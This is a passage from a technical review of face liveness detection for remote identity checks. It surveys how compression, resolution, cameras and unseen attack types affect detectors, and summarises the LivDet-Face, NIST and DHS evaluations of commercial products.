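Apps often compress a selfie before sending it to a server. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) explains that face matchers typically work on regions of about 100 × 100 pixels, so only very strong compression should harm them. Compression may harm attack detection more, because it can remove the pixel-level traces that detection relies on. A developer who compresses images as far as the matcher allows may therefore weaken attack detection without noticing.

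The effect of compression differed widely between two related tasks. *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023) tested a detector of manipulated videos. Compressing the videos with H.264, a common video format, cut its accuracy from 98% to 61.2%. *R-FLoRA* (2026) tested detection of morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces. Saving the test images as JPEG files at quality 90 or 70 (out of 100) barely changed the error, and lower quality settings still had a fairly limited effect.

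The two studies' results are compatible because the detectors, traces and compression methods differed. Neither study tested prints, screens or masks. The results suggest that a developer needs to measure how compression affects their own product, using files from its app.

### Resizing and resolution

Researchers have directly measured how much resizing harms attack detection. *Learning Generalized Spoof Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (2020) compares a network trained on whole faces shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels with one trained on patches of the same size cut from the original picture, which lose no detail. *PatchNet* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison, both with the usual two labels and with separate labels for each camera and attack material. All the tests used OULU-NPU, with different lighting and locations for training and testing. The figures are the average of BPCER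 and the APCER for the attack type that was detected least well.

| Detector | Resized face | Patches at full resolution |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Generalized Spoof Cues* | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| PatchNet, two labels | 6.25% | 3.54% |
| PatchNet, detailed labels | 5.63% | 1.88% |

Patches lowered the error every time, but the extra detail may not be the only reason. A patch also leaves out most of the person and the background, which makes it harder for the network to learn shortcuts. Wang and colleagues found that patches only 64 pixels wide worked much worse.

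Another experiment, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Multi-channel Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), seems to show that resolution hardly matters. Researchers shrank high-quality colour pictures by different amounts before passing them to a version of DeepPixBiS.

| Scale | Approximate face size in pixels | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 820 × 614 | 4.6% |
| 1/2 | 410 × 307 | 3.2% |
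| 1/4 | 205 × 154 | 9.1% |
| 1/5 | 164 × 123 | 3.2% |
| 1/10 | 82 × 61 | 5.3% |
| 1/20 | 41 × 31 | 5.5% |
| 1/40 | 20 × 15 | 10.4% |
| 1/80 | 10 × 8 | 16.9% |

The error rose clearly only when the face was about 20 pixels across. It was 9.1% at one quarter but 3.2% at the settings on either side, which suggests that differences of a few points here are mostly chance.

Two details of the experiment help explain the result. The network resized every face to 224 × 224 pixels, which removed the finest detail even from the full-size pictures. The test set also contained no prints, and only 126 of its 632 attacks were screens. The rest were masks, mannequins, make-up, tattoos and glasses, many of which differ from a genuine face in colour or shape, and those differences remain visible in a smaller image. High resolution is therefore most useful when the detector preserves it and has to find small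 traces such as print dots.

### Genuine pictures from poor cameras

Wang and colleagues trained on OULU-NPU, MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, tested on CASIA-FASD, and also reported results for each of its three cameras. The AUC was 98.1% for the best camera, 94.3% for the second and 88.5% for the third. They attribute the third camera's lower score to noise and compression in its pictures.

They then ranked types of picture by their network's measure of similarity to a genuine face from OULU-NPU, whose phone cameras are good. One type of attack from MSU-MFSD ranked above genuine faces from the poor CASIA-FASD camera and from the Replay-Attack webcam. A similar effect could explain why some products flag so many honest users in the dark.

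Wang and colleagues raised the AUC on OULU-NPU from 95.1% to 95.9% by relabelling genuine pictures from the poor cameras as attacks during training. This may be acceptable where every user has a good camera. A bank that did the same would raise its AUC by training the detector to reject customers with cheap phones.

A fairer remedy is to give the detector genuine pictures from the new camera for comparison. Wang and colleagues compared each test picture with ten genuine pictures from the same camera, which raised the AUC for the worst camera from 88.5% to 90.7%. The gain is modest, but the method needs no attack images, and a developer can easily collect ten genuine selfies on a new phone.

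The app can also ask for a better picture. Beszédeš (2021), in *Presentation Attack Detection Improved by Face Image Quality Assessment*, describes how Innovatrics grouped the genuine pictures that were difficult for its passive detector. The groups included overexposed, underexposed, blurry, low-contrast and backlit pictures, and pictures tinted by the wrong colour balance. Software can compare a new selfie with these groups and tell the user what to fix before making a liveness decision.

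In Innovatrics' tests on about 10,000 genuine pictures and 19,000 attacks, removing low-quality images reduced false alarms when the threshold let through between 0.1% and 10% of attacks. It did not help at stricter settings, because the remaining attacks were high-quality pictures. These are the vendor's own figures. Users sent back to find better light are still delayed.

### Smart glasses

With smart glasses, the person being checked no longer holds the camera. A border officer could wear the glasses and look at travellers as they approach. For *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026) used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to record 50 genuine volunteers and 15 people wearing silicone masks. Some recordings show a person seated in a car, one or two metres away. In the others, the person walks towards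 the glasses from about six metres, indoors or outdoors, so the size, sharpness and lighting of the face keep changing.

They also built a detector for these conditions. They trained it with a form of domain generalisation that discourages the network from relying on brightness and blur. Like most of the detectors they compared, it classifies single frames. They set the threshold on separate validation recordings, aiming for an APCER of 1%.

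| Trained on | Tested on | BPCER | APCER | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Walking | Walking | 24.7% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Walking | Car | 38.4% | 0.04% | 19.2% |
| Car | Walking | 2.0% | 20.5% | 11.3% |

The detector was almost perfect on people sitting in cars, but flagged a quarter of genuine people walking. When trained on walkers and tested in cars, it flagged many genuine people, but when trained in cars and tested on walkers, it accepted a fifth of the masks.

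The percentages are very uncertain. Ramachandra and colleagues repeated each test three times, each time with only ten genuine people and one mask in the test set. When training and testing both used walkers, the 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from 1.7% to 55.7%. The database's 297,000 images are all frames from videos of the same few people and four masks.

Everyone who wore a mask in the recordings also wore a wig and a hoodie, and Ramachandra and colleagues do not mention genuine volunteers doing the same. If genuine volunteers did not, a detector may also be able to score well by recognising the clothes. Silicone masks are the only attacks in the database, so it cannot be used to judge how well smart glasses would reveal a print or a screen.

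## Attacks that were absent from the training data

A vendor can collect training data for a new phone or a dark room by recruiting volunteers and photographing them, but it can't collect data for an attack that nobody on its staff has thought of.

### Why attacks are harder to sample than genuine users

A bank's genuine users are its customers, so it can draw a random sample of them. If the check raises no false alarms on a sample of 300, its true BPCER is probably below 1%, because a product with a BPCER of 1% would achieve this only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

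No such calculation works for attacks in general, because there is no complete list of attack instruments from which to draw a sample. A tester who presents one type of mask three hundred times can estimate how well the system detects that type, but not how well it detects an instrument that has never reached the laboratory.

An attacker who can try several kinds of attack will keep the one that works. Suppose a detector has a one-in-ten chance of being weak against each new kind of attack, independently of the others. Across ten new kinds, the chance that it is weak against at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

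### What training on known attacks guarantees

A detector's APCER for an attack type is the probability that it accepts an image of that type as genuine at its threshold. Developers can measure this rate for known attack types, but those results put no limit on the rate for a new type, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A limit exists only if the new attack resembles a known one. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two types of attack assign to any one set of images. Since G is such a set,

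P_new(G) ≤ P_k(G) + δ

If the detector accepts 2% of attempts using a known attack and δ is 0.1, it accepts at most 12% of attempts using the new one. If the two attacks never produce similar images, δ is 1 and the formula gives no useful limit. The developer can't measure δ without examples of the new attack.

A detector can also be very confident when it is wrong. In an invented example, a network measures one feature, x, which lies between 4 and 6 for genuine faces and between 1 and 3 for all the known attacks. It learns to compute z = 2(x − 3.5) and converts z into the probability that a face is genuine, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A new kind of attack with x = 9 would get p ≈ 0.99998, so the network would accept it. A detector that accepts only values from 4 to 6 would reject it.

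| Image | x | Probability of being genuine | Trained on known attacks | Accepts only 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack | 2 | 4.7% | Flags | Flags |
| Typical genuine user | 5 | 95.3% | Accepts | Accepts |
| New attack A | 9 | 99.998% | Accepts | Flags |
| New attack B | 5 | 95.3% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Genuine user in unusual light | 7 | 99.9% | Accepts | Flags |

The network scores attack A higher than a typical genuine user because it has learned only which direction leads away from the known attacks. The stricter detector stops attack A but also rejects the genuine user in unusual light. Neither the network nor the stricter detector stops attack B.

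### Blind competitions

LivDet-Face is a series of competitions in which the organisers keep the test images secret. For the 2024 edition, Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, tested nine image algorithms on 2,235 genuine and 15,277 attack images. The organisers supplied no training set, so each team used whatever data it had. The organisers named seven of the nine attack categories in advance and kept two secret, much as NIST does in its own evaluation. Every algorithm had to use a threshold of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

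| Entry | Average APCER | Worst category | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous (winner) | 8.5% | 35.1% (2D projection) | 1.3% |
| IDLive Face | 0.5% | 2.4% (print) | 10.6% |
| WVU, version 2 | 0.9% | 14.4% (bobblehead) | 18.9% |
| Aeminium | 2.8% | 21.3% (silicone mask) | 48.2% |
| UNLJ-FRI-FE | 5.2% | 28.6% (half cloth mask) | 98.3% |

The winner had the lowest average of APCER and BPCER, yet it accepted more than a third of the 2D projections, a category new to the competition. These made up only 9% of the attack images, while replays made up 56%, so the weakness had a limited effect on the average. IDLive Face, the single-image product that Mitek now sells, accepted none of the 2D projections. It was much safer than the winner when each was judged by its worst category, as ISO/IEC recommends for security decisions, but it wrongly flagged eight times as many genuine images as the winner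 did.

The winner detected the two undisclosed categories, high-quality 3D masks and video displays, better than it detected prints, which every team knew about. It accepted 3.6% of attacks in each undisclosed category and 12.7% of prints. Teams may still have trained on video attacks, since video replays appear in most public datasets.

The UNLJ-FRI-FE team trained on a single mask dataset with 17 people. Its algorithm caught about 95% of the attacks but also flagged nearly every genuine image as an attack, so it barely distinguished the two. Four of the nine algorithms flagged 48% or more of the genuine images.

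Extra sensors did not remove the problem either. The only complete system in the competition, from Dermalog, used a camera with depth and thermal sensors. It flagged none of the 33 genuine presentations as attacks, but accepted five of the 80 attacks, all of them 3D masks.

The Center for Identification Technology Research ran the 2026 edition with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, according to *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026). Incode (2026), an identity-verification company that took part, reports that 11 teams entered and that their submissions included 19 image algorithms. The organisers again withheld the test data, which covered ten attack types, including a new kind of 3D mask.

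Mitek (2026) announced that it had taken the top three places for single images, but gave no error rates. Incode won the video category with an average error of 4.74%, ahead of the next team's 8.94%. The 2024 video winner had an error of 4.13%, but the attack types changed between the two editions, so the higher error does not mean that detectors got worse. Schuckers (2026), the research centre's director, concludes in the talk *Challenges in Biometrics* that algorithms are improving but "PAD is still not a solved problem".

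### A new mask and five existing detectors

The LivDet-Face teams may have trained on some of the attacks they faced. Such overlap is less likely in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025). Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues recorded a type of mask that they believe no earlier study had used, and tested five published detectors on it without retraining them.

The dataset contains 3,760 genuine images of 100 people, taken with an iPhone 11 Pro. The abstract gives 51,281 attack images, but the dataset's four parts add up to 51,218. The parts cover masks presented in two ways on people and in two ways on mannequins. All the images are frames from short videos, and the attack images show only 28 different masks.

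Each detector had four versions, each trained on three of four public datasets (OULU-NPU, MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack and CelebA-Spoof). The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four kinds of presentation, each averaged over the four versions. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal.

| Detector | Equal error rate | BPCER when APCER is 5% |
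|---|---|---|
| DGUA | 3.4–4.4% | 3.1–3.8% |
| CF | 2.0–6.7% | 1.9–29.5% |
| FLIP | 5.9–15.7% | 6.7–41.7% |
| LMFD | 9.2–12.6% | 12.9–16.5% |
| GACD | 17.4–28.4% | 32.5–35.7% |

Detectors can sometimes catch attacks that were absent from their training data. DGUA, designed to detect unknown attacks, handled the masks about as well as many detectors handle familiar attacks on a new dataset. GACD, listed as GAC-FAS in the cross-dataset comparisons, had an average error of 6.5% there but did far worse on the masks.

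The averages don't show how badly single versions failed. CF's highest average BPCER is 29.5%, with a standard deviation of 40.7 percentage points. Three versions that flagged about 6% of genuine images and one that flagged about 100% would give these figures. A developer who trained only one version might have seen either result.

The masks, the phone, the rooms and the people were all new to these detectors, so the errors combine the effects of the attack and of domain shift. Manasa and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data.

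### Attacks on a working identity service

Criminals' attacks are the most relevant test, but researchers rarely see them. Ramoly, Komaty and colleagues, who wrote *A Novel and Responsible Dataset for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, are an exception because they had access to sessions from an industrial service. Some of them work at IDnow, an identity-verification company.

The SOTERIA dataset contains 8,400 genuine recordings and about 24,000 attack recordings. Seventy volunteers recorded themselves with five smartphones, both outdoors and indoors, with the indoor recordings made in normal and low light. The attacks are prints, as well as replays shown on phones, a television and a projector. A popular face matcher accepted 89% of the attacks as the person shown, so most would have succeeded if PAD had missed them.

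Ramoly and colleagues trained DeepPixBiS separately on Replay-Mobile, OULU-NPU and SOTERIA. They then ran all three versions on 20,000 sessions from the service, about 1,000 of which they had manually labelled as attacks. One type of attack, showing an identity document instead of taking a selfie, was in none of the training datasets. The table gives the APCER at the threshold where the two error rates are equal.

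| Attack | Share of attacks | Trained on Replay-Mobile | Trained on OULU-NPU | Trained on SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on a phone | 43.6% | 39.2% | 21.9% | 8.2% |
| Identity document | 19.3% | 57.2% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Video on a phone | 17.9% | 33.9% | 21.7% | 12.2% |
| Print | 12.2% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 17.9% |
| Photo on a monitor | 3.5% | 25.0% | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| Video on a monitor | 2.4% | 20.8% | 29.2% | 12.5% |

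The unseen type of attack was the hardest to detect for the version trained on Replay-Mobile, but the easiest for the other two. All three versions had trained on prints but still missed between 18% and 46% of them. A new example of a familiar type of attack can evidently differ more from the training images than an attack of an unseen type. The rates for monitors are rough because they are based on only about 60 attacks.

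The version trained on SOTERIA performed best in every row, with an equal error rate of 10.6%. At a stricter threshold that let through only 1% of attacks, it flagged 55.8% of genuine users, which Ramoly and colleagues call impractical. A newer detector might do better, but these results may also understate the problem, because most of the attacks took little effort and the people who labelled the sessions would have recorded any attack that fooled them as a genuine user.

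### Which attacks resemble each other

Names such as "print" and "replay" may be a poor guide to which attacks are similar for a detector. The Presentation Attack Similarity Index uses the detector's errors instead. Its developers took 11 kinds of print and screen attack from one dataset. They trained a network on genuine images and one kind of attack, measured its equal error rate on each of the others, and repeated this for all 11 kinds.

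This gives a list of error rates for each kind of attack used in training. The index for two kinds is the Pearson correlation between their lists, a and b:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here ā and b̄ are the averages of the two lists. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that detectors trained on either attack tend to find the same other attacks easy or hard. The average of each list shows how well that attack prepares a detector for the rest, which the index does not measure. For example, if training on one attack led to errors of 10%, 20% and 40% on three others, and training on a second led to errors of 30%, 40% and 60%, the index would be 1 even though the second always gave worse results.

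When trained on only one kind of attack, the best of four networks had an average equal error rate of 64.5% on other kinds, which is worse than guessing. The features it had learned made many of those attacks look more genuine than real faces. After training on ten kinds, the same network had an error of 0.7% on one of the easiest unseen kinds and 3.3% on one of the hardest.

The index sorted the attacks into three groups: paper, glossy surfaces and screens. The glossy group contained both prints and phone screens, which would be separate categories in a list of attack instruments. A developer with a limited budget could therefore collect a few attacks from each group instead of many from one. However, the groups differed slightly between networks, and the dataset contained no masks.

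### Detectors that model genuine faces

Since genuine faces are easier to sample, a detector could learn what they look like and flag everything else. The WVU team from West Virginia University entered such a detector in LivDet-Face 2024. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short description and then rebuilds the image from it. The team trained it only on genuine faces. If x is the original image with n pixel values and x̂ is the rebuilt one, the score is

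e(x) = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The network should rebuild genuine faces well and attacks badly, so a high score suggests an attack. The best version accepted only 0.9% of attacks overall and 0.4% of the 2D projections that so often defeated the winner, but it also flagged 18.9% of genuine images. A poor camera or strange lighting can raise the score as much as a mask does. Some attacks are also not unusual enough to be detected. The best version accepted 14.4% of the bobblehead images, although there were only 90 of them.

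The Aeminium team instead targeted specific attacks. Its entry combined five detectors, which looked for suspicious surroundings, prints, replays, moiré and masks, and used the most suspicious of the five scores. Each extra detector adds another chance of flagging a genuine user. If five detectors each flagged 5% of genuine users independently, together they would flag 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵). Aeminium's BPCER, the share of genuine users flagged as attacks, was 48.2%, which the team blames on the way it combined the scores. Both approaches therefore still faced a trade-off between missing attacks and rejecting genuine users.

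More recent work puts genuine faces at the centre but still trains on attacks. Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *DINOFAS*, adapt DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with low-rank adaptation. Their detector turns each face into a list of numbers z and compares it with a learned prototype c, which represents a typical genuine face. The score is the distance between the two after scaling both to length 1:

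d = ‖z/‖z‖ − c/‖c‖‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

θ is the angle between z and c, so d runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). Training penalises each image according to its label:

genuine: ln(1 + e^((d − 0.5)/0.1))

attack: 5 × ln(1 + e^((1.6 − d)/0.1))

The loss pulls genuine faces to within a distance of about 0.5 from the prototype (an angle of 29 degrees) and pushes attacks beyond 1.6 (106 degrees). Genuine faces must therefore form one tight cluster, while attacks can lie anywhere far from it. The attacks used in training still have a great influence, because at a distance of 0.8 an attack adds 40 to the loss and a genuine image adds 3.

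Two further parts are meant to make the features more general. One mixes the visual styles of images with the same label, so that the network relies less on cameras and lighting. The other learns to classify the type of attack, but the software stops this task from directly changing the features that both parts share.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested DINOFAS on SiW-Mv2, a dataset with 14 attack types, leaving one type out of training at a time and then testing on it. The attack type therefore differed between training and testing, but the dataset was the same. The half total error rate averaged 4.3%. It was below 1% for seven types, but 9.9% for prints and 19.6% for the worst type.

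An earlier detector that also uses a DINO network averaged 5.1%. DINOFAS did better on seven attack types and worse on five, and most of its advantage came from two kinds of make-up. Without those two, DINOFAS would average 3.9% and the earlier detector 2.8%. An average over attack types depends heavily on which types the dataset includes.

It is also unclear how much the focus on genuine faces contributes. In the leave-one-out protocol with four datasets, the full system had an average error of 9.1%, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary two-label classifier on the same network. With only the prototype loss and the style mixing, the error was 14.2%. The prototype helped only in combination with the other parts, one of which learns from attack labels. Several detectors without a prototype have reported errors of 2% to 4% in the same protocol, although their thresholds came from different procedures.

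### Does broader training data close the gap?

Many vendors and researchers suggest a simpler solution: collecting more kinds of attack. Mitek says it trained its detectors on more than 20 types, and they took the top places in a blind test. The version of DeepPixBiS trained on SOTERIA performed better on every kind of real attack than the two versions trained on older datasets. The experiment with 11 kinds of print and screen attack also supports collecting more kinds.

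These results do not separate the effect of attack variety from the effects of the datasets' other advantages. SOTERIA also has more people than Replay-Mobile or OULU-NPU, and its lighting is deliberately varied. Mitek's data covers many devices and demographic groups as well as many attacks. In the experiment with 11 kinds of attack, the training data always included attacks similar to the one left out, so δ was probably small. Testing a network on masks after training it only on prints and screens would have been harder.

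The largest collection so far is UniAttackData+, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) used for a competition. It covers 2,875 people and 54 attack types, of which 14 are physical attacks, such as prints, replays and masks, and 40 are digital manipulations. The 55,950 videos of physical attacks come from three earlier datasets, and almost three quarters show masks. In the competition, teams trained their models on simpler attacks and tested them on more sophisticated ones.

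The average of APCER and BPCER ranged from 0.14% for the winner to 32.8% for the last of the 12 finalists. All had the same labelled attacks to learn from, so a broad dataset does not ensure a good detector. Digital attacks make up 92% of the attack videos, so a detector could miss many masks and still have a low average. Ma and colleagues do not report results for physical attacks separately.

One of the best results would also be hard to reproduce in a product. The third-placed team, with an error of 0.53%, compared all the test images with 13 known genuine ones and labelled the 100 nearest as genuine. A bank that checks selfies one at a time has no complete set of test images to sort.

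Some teams added artificial attacks to their training data. The second-placed team simulated masks and digital forgeries, and the team from Incode added more than 5,000 simulated masks. Simulating attacks is cheaper than recording them and makes the data more varied, but it covers only attacks that the developers can imagine.

More varied training data is useful because it makes a new attack more likely to resemble one in the training data. But it doesn't let anyone estimate how often the detector will miss the remaining attacks, because nobody knows how much they differ from the training data. A vendor can add a new attack to the data only after someone has noticed it, and by then it may already have worked.

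## What government tests of commercial products found

Vendors choose the images and attacks used to produce their own accuracy figures. Since 2023, US government agencies have run three evaluations of commercial detectors on images the vendors had never seen. NIST ran the first, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the other two, a demonstration in 2024 and a series of tests called the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025.

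### NIST's 2023 evaluation

In January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 prototype algorithms to NIST. Ngan and colleagues ran them on about 20,000 attack and 21,000 genuine presentations, almost all of them still pictures. The pictures came from colour cameras in fixed positions, and each showed one cooperative person, roughly in the centre, with a neutral expression. They were more like passport photos than selfies taken at home.

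NIST used nine types of attack, all publicly documented. It originally planned not to name any of them, so that developers would not tune their software to the test. After seeing the results, it named only the types that several developers could already detect well and identified the rest by number. The table shows the lowest error rates that any algorithm achieved when detecting impersonation in still pictures.

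| Attack type | Pictures | APCER when BPCER is 1% | BPCER when APCER is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or tablet, frame and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Print or tablet, close-up | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20.0% |

NIST reports the error rate for silicone masks as 0 ± 0, but the true rate could be higher. NIST estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test scores, and because those scores contained no errors, neither did any of the samples. With 207 independent pictures, a detector that misses 1.4% of silicone masks would still have about a 5% chance of missing none.

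The table shows the best of 82 algorithms, and most did far worse. With BPCER limited to 1%, the median algorithm missed 40% of prints and tablets even when the frame and hands were visible.

That median is somewhat misleading, because some algorithms could not reach a BPCER of 1% at all. One of iProov's algorithms gave no result for 1.6% of genuine pictures, which NIST counts as false alarms. No threshold could therefore bring its BPCER down to 1%, so the results list it as missing 100% of attacks, even though it had the best result on type 1 when NIST limited APCER instead. Two algorithms from FacePhi also appear to miss every print and tablet, but with a BPCER of 1.1% or 1.2% they missed no more than 1%. Limiting APCER to 1% avoids this problem, and by that measure the median algorithm flagged 14% of genuine pictures.

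The software NIST tested is now nearly four years old. Howard and colleagues cite no later NIST round in their 2026 summary of earlier evaluations.

### Prints and screens in close-up

NIST tested print and tablet attacks twice, once with the frame and the attacker's hands usually visible and once zoomed in to hide them. With the share of genuine presentations wrongly flagged as attacks (BPCER) limited to 1%, 14 algorithms missed about 1% or less of the attacks in the wider views, but only one did so in the close-ups.

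Some of the best algorithms lost most of their ability to detect these attacks:

| Algorithm | Missed, frame visible | Missed, close-up |
|---|---|---|
| ID R&D, second entry | 0% | 0.5% |
| Alice Biometrics, second entry | 0% | 22% |
| Innovatrics, first entry | 1% | 35% |
| CyberLink, second entry | 1.6% | 60% |
| Veridas, first entry | 45% | 27% |

The large increases suggest that many detectors had relied on the frame and hands.

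Ngan and colleagues write that errors rose across all algorithms, but their detailed results include several exceptions, such as the Veridas entry. A closer view may have helped these algorithms by leaving more pixels for the face after resizing. Because of these exceptions, the median APCER barely changed, from 40% to 41%, even though many of the leading algorithms did worse. With APCER limited to 1% instead, the median BPCER rose from 14% to 54%.

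### Adding the scores of several algorithms

None of the 82 algorithms did well on every type of attack. For security decisions, ISO/IEC recommends judging each algorithm by the attack type it handled worst. By that measure, the best was ID R&D's second entry, which missed 42% of attacks of two undisclosed types.

Ngan and colleagues then tried score fusion by running four of the more accurate algorithms on the same picture and adding their scores. The table gives the APCER for each algorithm and for the sum, with BPCER limited to 1%.

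| Attack type | CyberLink | ID R&D | Kakao Brain | STCON | Sum of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or tablet, frame visible | 1.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Print or tablet, close-up | 60% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 6% | 0% |
| Silicone mask | 1% | 2% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Type 1 | 18% | 10% | 7% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 42% | 66% | 19% | 10% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 6% | 72% | 0.6% |

Adding scores helps when the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose four detectors give a mask scores of −0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, where a higher score means "more like an attack", and give a genuine face 0.4, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. The first detector wrongly scores the genuine face higher than the mask, but the other three correct this, and the sums are 1.6 for the mask and −2.0 for the genuine face. The Aeminium entry in LivDet-Face instead used whichever of its five scores most strongly indicated an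 attack, so the other scores could not outweigh a false alarm.

The reported gain is probably somewhat too large, because Ngan and colleagues chose the four algorithms for having done well on these same test images. The combination might do less well on new ones. Fusion also takes more computing time. Each of the four algorithms took between 2.0 and 3.7 seconds on NIST's server, so running them one after another would take about 11 seconds.

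Combining algorithms did not always beat using the best one alone. In the evasion tests, the combination of four algorithms missed 15% of close-up prints and tablets, while the best single algorithm missed 6%. Even in the impersonation tests, the combination missed one in ten attacks of type 4.

### Impersonation and evasion

Of the 82 algorithms, 27 had separate functions for detecting impersonation and evasion, so NIST could run both on the same attacks. The impersonation function usually did better. With BPCER limited to 1%, CyberLink's second entry missed 1% of silicone masks with its impersonation function and 60% with its evasion function.

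Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers tune each function to particular attacks. Evasion also covers a wider range of appearances, including ordinary surgical and fabric masks. Two algorithms from Rank One detected these masks without error. An agency that wants to catch people enrolling twice cannot rely on a product's impersonation results.

### Still pictures and videos

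NIST had both a video and a still picture from the same session for 538 genuine presentations and 79 impersonation attacks. Ngan and colleagues list the ten algorithms that missed the fewest attacks on video at a BPCER of 1%. Seven of them missed fewer attacks on video than on stills, two missed the same share, and one missed more.

The largest improvement in this list was six percentage points, or about five of the 79 attacks. The comparison slightly favours video, because Ngan and colleagues picked these ten algorithms for their results on video. Video made a much greater difference for a few other algorithms. To limit APCER to 1%, one from HyperVerge had to flag every genuine user on still pictures, but only 7% of them on video.

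Video helped less consistently with detecting evasion. Of the ten algorithms that did best on video, three missed more attacks on video than on stills. Aware's second entry missed 68% of attacks on stills and 81% on video.

The videos typically lasted 25 seconds, far longer than it takes to capture a selfie, and had been compressed by a factor of 30 to 50. The extra frames added evidence of movement, but the compression may have removed some fine texture, and the test did not measure these effects separately.

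### Differences between groups of people

Ngan and colleagues also checked whether the algorithms flagged some groups of genuine users more often than others. For each algorithm, they set the threshold so that it flagged about 3% of white men, then measured BPCER at that threshold for white women and for Black and Asian men and women. The rates differed between groups, but no group consistently had the highest rate across algorithms.

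Group sizes ranged from 665 pictures of Asian men to 9,265 of white women. If an algorithm's true BPCER for Asian men were 3%, chance alone could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 1.7% to 4.3%. The analysis did not cover age, for which DHS later found clear differences among active products.

### The DHS demonstration of 2024

DHS used phones instead of fixed cameras and tested both active and passive products. It accepted 15 of 17 applications for passive products and six of eight for active ones, and 661 volunteers took part, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the testers also presented more than 1,200 attacks.

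DHS asked vendors to aim for a BPCER of 1% and set a benchmark of less than 3% for both BPCER and APCER. It tested each product on several phones and reported that product's highest error rates. Nine of the 15 passive products met the benchmark for BPCER, and two stopped every attack.

One of those two, ID R&D's IDLive Face, met the BPCER benchmark on both Android phones but missed it on the iPhone 14, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. The other product missed it on all three phones. So no passive product both stopped every attack and kept BPCER below 3% on every phone.

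Paravision, another vendor, had the lowest combined error, with a BPCER of 0.3% and an APCER of 3.3%, according to its own *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor*. Its APCER was still slightly above the benchmark.

One passive product flagged 38% of genuine users, while the median product flagged none. One product in the demonstration missed 88% of printouts and screens, while the median product missed 2%. A bank therefore could not assume that every commercial product would stop even these basic attacks.

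None of the six active products met the benchmark for BPCER. Their BPCERs ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, and a session took between 22 and nearly 40 seconds. Two of the six stopped every attack. Each product ran on two types of phone. Of the 12 combinations of product and phone, ten met the benchmark for the simplest class of attacks, but only six met it for the two more sophisticated classes, Biometric Update reports.

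Active products failed 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Older users may have found the prompts harder to follow, but the error rates do not show the reason. DHS found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone. For each demographic characteristic, one or two of the 15 passive products had a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one such result in 15 tests.

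The passive products had a clear advantage because DHS tested them on stored pictures that volunteers had taken in good light under staff supervision, while people had to operate the active products themselves during the test. Howard and colleagues later showed that many passive products flag more genuine users in low light or with auto-capture.

### The DHS rally of 2025

The rally was a year-long series with separate phases for matching selfies to documents, checking the documents and detecting presentation attacks, as Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* describes. The last phase tested 12 passive and six active products with 645 volunteers on an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7, according to Paravision (2026), which entered a passive product. DHS divided the attacks into three classes:

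- Class A covers low-effort attacks, such as printouts and screens.
- Class B covers moderate-effort attacks, such as masks and cut-out photos.
- Class C covers high-effort attacks that need specialised or more expensive equipment.

For each measure, DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal. The threshold for BPCER was 5%. The table shows how many products met the threshold, based on results described by Biometric Update and Paravision.

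| Requirement | Passive (12) | Active (6) |
|---|---|---|
| BPCER | 8 | 2 |
| APCER | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Most passive products let genuine users through but failed on attacks. Paravision's was the exception, with an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER of about 0.5%. Incode reports that its product had the second-lowest APCER in the passive group. According to Paravision, the second-lowest APCER was eight times its own, which would be about 14%.

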